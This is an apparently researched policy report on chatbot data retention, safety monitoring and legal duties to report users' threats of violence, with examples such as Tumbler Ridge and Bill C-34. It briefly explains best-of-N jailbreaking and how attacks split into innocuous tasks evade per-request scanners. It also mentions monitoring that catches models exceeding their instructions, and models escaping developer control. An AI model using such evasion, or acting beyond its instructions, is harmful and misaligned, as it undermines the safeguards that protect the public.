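At OpenAI, only suspected child sexual abuse material automatically overrides zero data retention. The company scans uploaded images and files for it, and if a classifier detects a possible match, it keeps the image for a person to check. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) attributes this to American law, which requires providers to report apparent abuse material. The exception also suits this kind of evidence because the image is itself the crime, so a reviewer can often confirm it from the picture alone, whereas a sentence about shooting people proves little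 without the surrounding conversation.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, across all its services.

For other severe harms, zero retention can end only after a decision about a particular customer. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and employees may read it. Under a milder option, OpenAI encrypts the content it stores and allows no human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before doing either. The notice lets honest customers stop sending sensitive material, but it also warns dishonest ones.

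Zero retention has no automatic exception for threats of ordinary violence. If an employee typed the depot message into a workplace tool covered by zero retention, OpenAI's software could flag the message as it passed through, but no reviewer there could later read the rest of the conversation. Only the employer might have a copy. This is a drawback of zero retention, though perhaps a small one, because people probably confide less in a tool that belongs to their employer.

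### Tighter logging for the strongest models

In 2026, Anthropic made data storage depend on how capable a model is. Since 9 June, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. Business customers with zero retention had to give it up for these models or use older ones. The change did not affect consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

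The company argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A spying campaign can likewise consist of many tasks that each look like routine programming. A scanner can't connect these requests if each message is deleted once it has been answered. OpenAI agrees. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

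Anthropic also limits who can read the conversations it stores. By default, no employee can open them. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These controls protect against curious employees, but a court could still order the company to hand over what it holds.

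In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a different design, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search for patterns across a customer's related requests. The content stays on servers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but not the text that triggered it, and can use this information to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant text.

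The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check this claim until the company published a technical paper. OpenAI has since released one, which makes the design easier to examine but doesn't show how many attacks the system catches or how many false alerts it sends.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called its data retention requirement essential but predicted that customers would dislike it. Customers did dislike it, and Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, medical and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. Within weeks, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data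 in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems check a rolling window of that data for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, and send warnings to the customer's staff.

Willing's headline overstates the retreat. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default retention period, including for the newly released Fable 5.2. Eligible organisations could use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time while the new system was being introduced.

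Anthropic's evidence supports the need to keep data long enough to compare requests, but it does not show that Anthropic has to hold the data itself. The new design allows the data to be kept without Anthropic holding it. The design is weakest when the customer is also the attacker. A bank's security team can deal with a rogue employee or a stolen password, but a front company set up by hackers would receive the warnings about itself. Vetting customers reduces this risk. During the transition, Anthropic also continues to run its real-time classifiers on all traffic and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it.

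Google applies similar rules to other companies' models on its cloud. It designates Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and several recent OpenAI model families as "Advanced AI", and keeps all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's provider approves an exemption. It may also keep logs for the same period, inside the customer's environment, for a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Customers with master agreements are again exempt from human review.

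### Catastrophe in deaths and dollars

The companies justify these measures by the scale of harm a strong model could help cause. Some of their safety frameworks, and the laws modelled on them, quantify that harm.

| Document | Casualties | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Thousands dead, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
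| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |

New York later amended its act to follow California's more closely. California also counts only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

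OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company set a high threshold so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. The threshold is at least 40 times California's for casualties and at least 200 times California's for financial damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

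All these figures are far above the eight people killed at Tumbler Ridge. They are meant to help developers and legislators decide which abilities in a model require extra precautions. They would be useless as thresholds for reading a conversation or calling the police, because a company that used its own framework's definition of "severe" to decide when to report a user would ignore almost every murder.

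Crossing one of these thresholds does not by itself lead to more surveillance. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to store or read users' conversations. Anthropic describes its scaling policy in general terms, as a commitment to add security and deployment safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities. In May 2025, the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because of the risk that the model could help someone make a weapon. It added classifiers and secured the model against theft, but zero retention remained available. Storing conversations became compulsory for more capable models under the covered-model rule of 2026.

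Soon afterwards, in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the company's own highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical", because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Many of the new safeguards apply to OpenAI itself, such as stricter isolation of the model during development, but others affect customers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and it monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, to catch the model misbehaving.

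That last measure is meant to detect when a model exceeds its instructions, but it also involves monitoring users, because software cannot detect this without examining the instructions they gave. The intrusion would be slight if a company used the results only to correct the model. A company that also used them to look for suspicious customers would be introducing a new form of user surveillance and would need to justify it as such.

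Anthropic and OpenAI both feared that their models could assist serious cyberattacks, but the severity of that danger did not by itself determine their policies. Anthropic required storage by default for its most capable models, while OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its own. The policies differed because the companies had different beliefs about what a less intrusive system could detect.

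### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Some safety questions concern users as a group, such as whether people have started to use a chatbot for a new kind of fraud. To answer them, Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in December 2024 that studies summaries of large numbers of conversations. It works in stages:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and tries to leave out identifying details.
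2. The system groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and analysts see only what passes.

Suppose 3,000 users ask how to dispute a parking fine and another describes a rare illness in a named village. Analysts would see a group of conversations about parking fines but not the illness, either because the model left out the details or because too few people had written about it.

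Anthropic tested Clio's privacy protections by having a model rate how easily the text at different stages could identify someone. Private information became rarer from stage to stage and was almost absent from the final descriptions. To test accuracy, the company created nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94 percent accuracy. These results are good, but they come from the developer's own tests under conditions it chose, and they do not mathematically guarantee privacy. Differential privacy, a stricter method, limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. Clio has no such limit, so someone might, for instance, be able to push a particular person's group over the minimum size by flooding the service with fake conversations resembling that person's.

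Coordinated abuse leaves a pattern, which helped Anthropic use Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with similar prompts. Clio also showed that the ordinary classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless questions about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Such findings can improve a scanner for every user without anyone reading a particular user's conversations.

The same design makes Clio nearly useless against a lone attacker. If the ten users planning attacks in the earlier example of a service with 100 million users each planned alone and wrote about it differently, Clio would probably scatter their conversations among thousands of groups about guns, anger or work, or put them in groups too small for analysts to see. Lowering the minimum group size would reveal more rare cases but remove the protection that makes the system private. When Anthropic uses Clio to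 investigate abuse, a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to accounts, and from then on the individual threshold should apply.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep conversations it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles and feared that users were deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

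The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and most API traffic. OpenAI had to indefinitely keep conversations that users had deleted and temporary chats meant to be deleted within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people with no part in the lawsuit, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but OpenAI still had to keep some of what it had already stored.

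The judge required this storage to protect evidence in a commercial dispute, not because of a threat to anyone's safety. That aim was legitimate, and OpenAI kept the preserved data separate and limited access to a small legal and security team. Even so, a person who had deleted a conversation about an abortion or a crime could no longer rely on the deletion, and most users were in no position to object.

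The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to API customers with zero retention. The zero-retention customers had no stored data to preserve. A company's internal rules about who may read a log do not bind a judge, and this is the strongest practical argument for not storing data.

The publishers also wanted to examine conversations OpenAI already held. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to remove identifying details from a sample of 20 million chats and give the sample to the publishers. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names reduces the harm, but users often describe their lives in enough detail that people who know them could recognise them.

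### How much storage the safety case supports

The publishers' lawsuit illustrates the critics' main reply to the case for logging, that people find uses for stored data that nobody mentioned when the company collected it. Governments seek the data too. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information about users and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and some of the requests no doubt concerned grave crimes, but they show that investigators already treat chat logs as a source of evidence.

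Companies can reply that written limits on how they use data also protect users. Google, for example, promises to use its cloud abuse logs only to look for violations and never to train models. Such a promise restrains the company but does less to restrain courts, thieves or the company's later management, who could change the terms for new data. Encryption keys held by the customer offer stronger protection because the provider cannot read the content.

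Safety also justifies much less storage than most consumers are subject to. Anthropic considers 30 days enough for its standard search for sophisticated attacks on its most capable models. If that is right, detecting such attacks cannot explain why Gemini and Copilot keep ordinary conversations for 18 months by default. The main reasons must be different, such as letting users return to old chats or helping the companies improve and personalise their products. Users can reasonably accept those reasons, but the companies should not present them as safety measures.

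Companies have more reason to keep flagged conversations for longer. OpenAI suspended the Tumbler Ridge account eight months before the killings, so a 30-day limit would have erased the earlier conversations long before then. A longer period lets a company reconsider a case when new evidence arrives, and it affects far fewer people than storing every conversation that long. It would be easier to defend if it applied only to flags for serious harm, and if the company deleted both the text and the score as soon as a reviewer found the flag to be false.

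## When the law permits or requires a report of a threat

A company that finds a threat of violence in its stored conversations may usually tell the police, but in most places it doesn't have to. Van Dort notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a Minnesota law journal, that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, and would have broken no American law either. Duties to report do exist in related situations, such as when a patient threatens someone during therapy or a customer uploads an image of child abuse. Most proposals for chatbots borrow from one of these duties.

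### The therapist's duty to protect

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, revealed that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts that the clinicians told the campus police, orally and in writing, that they thought he needed to be confined. The officers found him rational and let him go after making him promise to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

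In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone they could reasonably identify must take reasonable care to protect that person. The clinicians in the case had told the police but had not warned Tarasoff, though people often cite the case as an argument for telling the police. An AI company that reports a user similarly leaves officers to decide what to do, and it often cannot reach the person in danger.

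Therapists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence, and in 1985 California's legislature narrowed their liability, which had depended on what a competent therapist should have foreseen. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist is now liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

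Section 43.92 does not require a threat to be imminent, while section 56.10 permits therapists to disclose a threat that is both serious and imminent. On the wording of these sections, if a patient names a victim but plans the killing for next summer, the therapist has a duty to act, but the permission in section 56.10 does not cover disclosing the threat.

Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that only permit therapists to disclose threats, and four that do neither.

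### Permissions to break a confidence

The American health-privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.512(j), lets doctors, hospitals and health insurers disclose information if they believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. It does not require an identifiable victim. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to reduce the danger, and can be the target of the threat. The rule presumes good faith if the person disclosing had actual knowledge or relied on a credible account from someone apparently in a position to know.

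Under the same rule, a hospital may help the police identify a patient who admits to taking part in a violent crime, unless the patient made the admission in therapy or while asking for therapy. Someone who seeks therapy over a past assault therefore has more protection than someone who is planning one. General-purpose chatbot companies are not health-care providers, so neither the permission nor the protection normally applies to them.

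The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids providers of communication services to disclose the contents of customers' messages, with some exceptions. Under the emergency exception, 18 USC 2702(b)(8), a provider may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a risk of death or serious physical injury to "any person" requires it to do so without delay. "Any person" can include the user, so the exception can cover a suicide attempt. The wording also requires the disclosure to be urgent but doesn't explicitly require the harm to be imminent. If the police need several days to find a user who has bought a gun for an attack on an unknown date, a provider could argue that it must tell them now.

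Another exception allows a provider to give the police messages that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, however minor. A company that scans conversations to find dangerous users would struggle to argue that it obtained the messages inadvertently.

In Canada, the leading case on disclosing threats made in confidence is *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man charged with a violent sexual assault told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver. Lawyer-client privilege, the strongest duty of confidence in Canadian law, covered the psychiatrist's report. The Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger and named three factors: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a risk of death or serious bodily harm, and imminence. It considered a threat imminent if it created a sense of urgency, even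 without a set date, but thought a remark made in a fleeting fit of anger would usually fall short. It also held that if public safety can override lawyer-client privilege, it can override every lesser duty of confidence.

Canada's federal privacy statute permits a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Unlike American law, it requires the company to tell the person concerned in writing, without delay, that it has made the disclosure. But a company can avoid that requirement by using a separate permission, which has no severity threshold and covers information that the company has reasonable grounds to believe relates to a past, present or impending breach of the law.

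### Is a chatbot a communications service?

Nobody yet knows whether the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Speakers at a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots probably fit both definitions. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, examined an affidavit in which a federal agent seeking ChatGPT data cited the Act. The centre inferred that the agent considered OpenAI subject to the Act, a view that would not bind a court, but found the affidavit vague on the details.

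The main argument against coverage is that an email provider carries a message to somebody else, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own system. The Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and the company might claim to be the recipient. The Act also protects data held by a remote computing service only if the provider keeps it solely for storage or processing and has no authority to read it for other purposes. A company that trains models on conversations, or uses them to personalise advertising, may not meet that condition. Its users could then have less protection against voluntary disclosure to the police than users of a company that makes less use of their data.

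Whether the Act applies makes little difference to the depot message in its most alarming form, because a company could report a message mentioning a loaded rifle and a six o'clock shift either way. It matters for less serious conduct. If the Act applies, a company generally cannot voluntarily disclose a conversation about shoplifting or drug use without the user's valid consent. If it does not apply, the company's own privacy policy may be the main limit, and several companies' policies allow disclosure to protect property. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same two definitions also help determine the reach of American foreign-intelligence surveillance and of agreements on access to data held abroad.

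Cheon and colleagues avoid the question by using the emergency exception only as a benchmark for what a company ought to do. That is reasonable for an ethical argument, but it leaves users without a reliable legal minimum.

### Europe's duty to report a suspicion

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further than any of these permissions. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. This duty applies to hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large platforms. The Act does not require them to monitor everything their users store, so the duty begins only once they know of the material.

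Scholars also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. Some argue that people who use a language model request information but provide hardly any. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) accepts that the model's answers fall outside the definition, but finds a stronger case for including users' prompts and the instructions people write for customised versions of ChatGPT. Prompts are the relevant part for reports of violence, because a user would describe an attack there. If the paper is right about prompts, a chatbot company with European users may already have the duty that Canadian and American reformers are proposing.

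### Child abuse material

American law imposes one strict reporting duty on online services. Under 18 USC 2258A, a provider that has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, though it has no duty to search for such material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and forwards reports to the police. According to Van Dort, the maximum fine for failing to report is $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones, with higher fines for repeated violations.

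The duty to report applies even if no child is in imminent danger and the provider doesn't know who the child is. It makes sense not to require imminence, because the circulation of the image is already harming the child. If a provider learns that an offence may be planned or imminent, it may report this but doesn't have to.

This duty produces far more reports than any voluntary system. OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. It made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter, so on a quarterly basis the reports outnumber the referrals by roughly 300 to one. The ratio is little guide to how common the two dangers are, because software can match a known image much more easily than recognise an intention. But it indicates how many reports a duty without an imminence test can generate. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by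 Grossman and colleagues that found poor-quality reports and overloaded police even in this system.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Harm | Timing | Target | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 43.92 | Serious physical violence | No test | Reasonably identifiable victim | A threat the patient communicated | Duty on therapists |
| US health-privacy rule | Serious threat to health or safety | Imminent | A person or the public | Good-faith belief | Permission |
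| Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | Death or serious physical injury | Disclosure cannot wait | Any person | Good-faith belief | Permission |
| *Smith v. Jones* | Death or serious bodily harm | Urgent, though a date is unnecessary | Identifiable person or group | Clear risk | Permission |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Crime threatening life or safety | No test; past crimes count | Any person | Suspicion | Duty on hosting services |
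| 18 USC 2258A | Apparent child sexual abuse material | No test | No test | Actual knowledge | Duty on online providers |

The differences matter most for the hardest version of the depot message, in which the user has a rifle for an attack but mentions no place or date. A Californian therapist would have no duty under section 43.92 because no victim is identifiable, and the test in *Smith v. Jones* would probably not be met for the same reason. The Stored Communications Act arguably permits a report. Article 18 would probably require one, since a declared plan and a weapon are good grounds for suspecting that a crime is likely.

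Article 18 is also the hardest to apply to the sacked worker who rages for ten minutes and then asks about unemployment benefit. A company that expects to be penalized for failing to report a threat, but not for a mistaken report, may treat anger as grounds for suspicion. The American provisions have the opposite weakness because they only permit reports, so a company can comply with all of them without reporting anything, no matter what it has read.

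### Proposals for a duty on AI companies

Lior would extend a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies and let courts develop it case by case. The duty would arise from what a company knows. In the Tumbler Ridge case, software had flagged the conversations and employees had read them, so OpenAI could not claim it was unaware of them. Lior's other example is *Gavalas v. Google*, a March 2026 lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had become attached to the Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that the system flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Google might have met a duty to protect, which is broader than a duty to report, by limiting his access or alerting an emergency contact.

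An American court could adopt such a duty without new legislation. *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses an article proposing the same duty for therapy apps and calls the argument legally plausible, because judges created the original duty themselves. Lior also finds the duty attractive because a negligence claim concerns what the company's people did with a warning, so a court need not decide whether the AI model was a defective product.

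Lior also argues that the duty would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, since the companies have weaker obligations of confidentiality to override. This is the least persuasive part of the case, because a user who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot can lose as much from disclosure as a patient can, and weak legal protection is a poor reason to expose the user further. It would be fairer to create the confidentiality and the exception together. Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, has suggested that conversations with AI might deserve a privilege like the one for therapy. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the lab's co-director, Ryan Calo, replies that such protection does not necessarily hold when harm is pending.

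Lior acknowledges that trained therapists predict violence badly, and that a company's moderators have less training and far more people to assess. Lior also notes that many threats name no victim, so it is unclear to whom the company would owe the duty. A broad duty might encourage companies to watch users more closely, or to stop looking so that they don't learn of threats, although Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness.

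Liability would also distort the break-even calculation. A company that could owe millions for a missed case and nothing for a false alarm would give almost no weight to the harm of a false alarm and report even when violence was very unlikely. Juries would see only cases that ended in violence, where the warning signs look obvious in hindsight. California's statute partly addresses this by limiting the duty to threats the patient actually communicated. A rule for AI companies could also impose liability for reckless reports.

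Van Dort prefers a statute modelled on the child abuse law. Providers would have to report to a tipline any content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. The tipline would consult a body of experts, who would decide whether to involve the police, so the decision would no longer rest with a company worried about its reputation. Experts who saw threats from many services could also learn which threats tend to be real, and might notice one person making threats on several services. Van Dort concedes that the law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether there was a credible threat of imminent harm.

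The drawback is the number of false flags. In the earlier example of a service with 100 million users, if the company sent every flag to the tipline, people outside the company would read the conversations of about 10,000 harmless users to find nine planners. Requiring an employee to review each case first would remove most of the false flags but return much of the decision to the company.

A tipline could also face a constitutional problem. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as a government body or agent, and held that it had conducted a search when it opened a user's email and attachments, most of which the provider had not viewed. If a tipline for violent threats had the same status, its experts might need a warrant to read a conversation that no company employee had read. A law that required companies to scan for threats would be even more open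 to constitutional challenge, because the companies might then be searching on the government's behalf.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column written soon after the shooting, Canadian law professor Geist opposes lower reporting thresholds. Geist argues that the same standards would presumably spread to email, text messages and stored documents, until they covered almost everything people write. In Geist's view, the real failure was that a government minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to learn what their rules were. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the total number of reports they make. If the standards then look too strict, Geist says, the government can develop uniform ones.

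Transparency is less burdensome than a duty to report and would provide evidence that the debate now lacks. It would not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge by itself, since OpenAI could have published its threshold and still judged that the account fell below it.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government has so far chosen something close to Geist's approach. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot operators to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Under section 58, the plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any," that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The operator must also state how many notifications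 it made, to which police forces and in what circumstances.

The words "if any" mean that an operator need not have criteria, and section 58 does not require it to report anyone. The section does not mention imminence or an identifiable target, but this omission affects only what the operator must disclose to the regulator.

Operators would have to publish their plans, but the published versions would omit the circumstances of any notification and any details about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. Operators could also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some might try to claim that their reporting criteria qualify. Accredited researchers could obtain other data under the bill, but not the circumstances of notifications. The most useful missing figure is the share of reports that proved well founded. Without it, a high number of reports could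 mean either vigilance or carelessness. The bill allows regulations to add further items to the plan.

Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone. This measure is milder than a police report, and its threshold is correspondingly lower. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has a narrower rule. Since January 2026, it has required operators to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of referrals to a state office for suicide prevention.

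Section 52 of the Canadian bill could turn out to be more important. It would require operators to take any further measures that regulations prescribe for the same situations. Its wording does not exclude a requirement to notify the police, so regulations could later create a duty to report without another vote in Parliament. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, testimony to the parliamentary committee studying the bill, Geist (2026) pointed to the number of issues that the bill leaves to regulation.

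In the Epoch Times column *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy ... at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, objects to the police provisions. Neilson argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to report doubtful cases, giving the police private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's authorisation to obtain. Neilson adds that operators can comply with section 51 only by monitoring every conversation.

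The point about monitoring is right, because software can't interrupt a conversation over an intention it has not detected. Neilson's reading of section 51 as a route to the police is weaker. The section requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, but does not require the operator to send the conversation anywhere. The bill also attaches no penalty to a decision not to report. Even so, a company that must file its criteria with a regulator after a massacre has an incentive to lower its reporting threshold, and would face no matching pressure from users it reported by mistake.

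The warrant argument also applies to voluntary reports under existing law. A warrant requirement restrains the police from searching for evidence, but it offers much less protection when a company volunteers it. The concern would be stronger if regulations under section 52 made reporting compulsory, because the state would then be causing the disclosure. Department of Justice Canada's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled on 19 October, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill engages. According to the statement, a law that authorises such an intrusion must go no further than reasonably necessary. The statement is meant to inform debate and is not a legal opinion.

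The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained, and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, told the committee he was open to changes, and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass. The main disputes concern a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of an AI safety campaign group, told The Canadian Press in *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that the bill was an important first step whose effect would depend on the details. For police reports, most of those details would come from the companies' own criteria and from regulations that do not yet exist.

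## When AI companies report a user to the police

OpenAI already had criteria for police referrals (reports to the police on its own initiative) when its software flagged an account in June 2025. After the account's owner carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the company's vice president of global policy described OpenAI's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

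### The account OpenAI did not report

The software passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to tell the police. *Deaths linked to chatbots*, an online list of such cases, describes the posts as scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

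On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). When the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

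The ban was a milder measure than a police report, but it achieved little. The user could still use ChatGPT, and OpenAI no longer connected the new conversations with the ones its reviewers had read.

Whether a report would have prevented the attack is uncertain, partly because the police already knew the household. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said afterwards that officers had visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A report in June 2025 would have given those officers new and useful information, since violent writing is more worrying when it comes from someone who is already a concern and may have access to guns. But the police had been worried before and the attack still happened, so the evidence shows at most that OpenAI removed one chance to intervene by not reporting the user.

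O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today, because it had since loosened its criteria. The company had begun revising them with outside experts "several months" before the letter of 26 February. If the looser criteria were in force before the attack, OpenAI apparently did not reassess the accounts it had recently banned for violence. Doing so would have taken little work, since reviewers had already identified those accounts, and it might have flagged this one.

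### From planning to risk

OpenAI has described its threshold in several ways. Cheon and colleagues quote the August 2025 version from a notice called *Helping people when they need it most*.

| Date | What triggers a report | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as the letter describes it | "Credible and imminent planning" | Refers the case |
| August 2025 notice | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "May" refer it |
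| February 2026 letter | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user doesn't discuss the target, means and timing | Treats the case as meriting referral |
| April 2026 statement | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility | Notifies the police |

The April 2026 statement changed "may refer" to "notify", which turned a permission into something close to a promise. It also dropped the words "serious physical", although the surrounding text is about violence. The most important change is from planning to risk. A reviewer can check whether a conversation contains a plan, but assessing risk requires a prediction about the user, and two careful reviewers can read the same words and disagree.

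Under the older wording, a reviewer who found no target, weapon or date had a good reason to close the file. That is no longer enough, and the reviewer now has to infer the danger from other evidence, which OpenAI says includes the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. Someone might return to the same massacre every night for a month, begin to write about it in the first person and then say goodbye to people, without ever stating a plan. The looser test can catch that user, but it can also catch lonely teenagers with a morbid interest in massacres, who are far more common.

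Imminence is harder to judge when a user doesn't say when they will act. OpenAI still requires imminence, but its April 2026 statement also allows for a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". Taken literally, a potential risk covers almost any angry user, so OpenAI must be applying a stricter test in practice. It refers to "structured criteria" for assessing the most worrying cases but has not published them.

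Loosening the threshold does not help if the company fails to act on cases that already meet a strict one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a California woman whose stalker used the chatbot. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named his targets. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI warned none of them and did not suspend his access. If a court finds this is true, the company misjudged the case, and changing the published wording would not have corrected that.

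### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so this is about one referral for every four million users.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the reports, what share concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or the figure for any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria increased reporting. Without outcomes, they also can't tell how many attacks the referrals disrupted.

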